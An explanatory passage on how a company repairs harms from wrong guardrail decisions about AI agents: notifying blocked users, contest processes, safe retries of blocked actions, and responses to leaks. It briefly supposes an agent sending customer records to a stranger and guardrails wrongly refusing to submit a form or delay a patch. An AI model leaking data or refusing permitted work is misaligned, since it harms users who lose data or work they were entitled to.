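Deleting a rule does not help the people it has already affected. The company should use its decision logs to find everyone whose work the rule blocked and tell them, because many will not know that a rule was responsible. For example, a visitor whom a Cloudflare customer mistook for a bot probably saw only that a website would not open.

Chen and colleagues describe a process for challenging a decision. The operator suspends or limits the disputed item, adds the evidence against it, checks what else needs repair and gives the user a record of the outcome. They say complete versions are rare, and none of the 12 groups of evaluations in their survey tests one.

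Some wrong decisions are easy to correct. During its outage, Cloudflare's email security service failed to move some messages automatically, and the company later reviewed and corrected all of them. Blocked agent actions need more care, because rerunning them all could pay an invoice twice or install an outdated version of a program. Chen and colleagues' AID-Guard system deals with a related problem, in which it is unclear whether an action took effect. It allows another attempt only after confirming that the first did nothing. Before repeating a blocked action, a company should also ask the user whether they still want it.

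When a rule wrongly allows an action, the effects often cannot be reversed. If the rule let an agent send customer records to a stranger, withdrawing it prevents further leaks but does not bring the records back. The company still has to search its logs for everything the rule allowed, replace any exposed keys and warn the customers.

Wrong refusals can also cause permanent losses. An applicant may miss a deadline because a guardrail refused to submit a form, or a refusal may delay a security patch until after the attack it would have stopped. The company can ask for an extension or pay for the damage, but only if it identifies the people affected.
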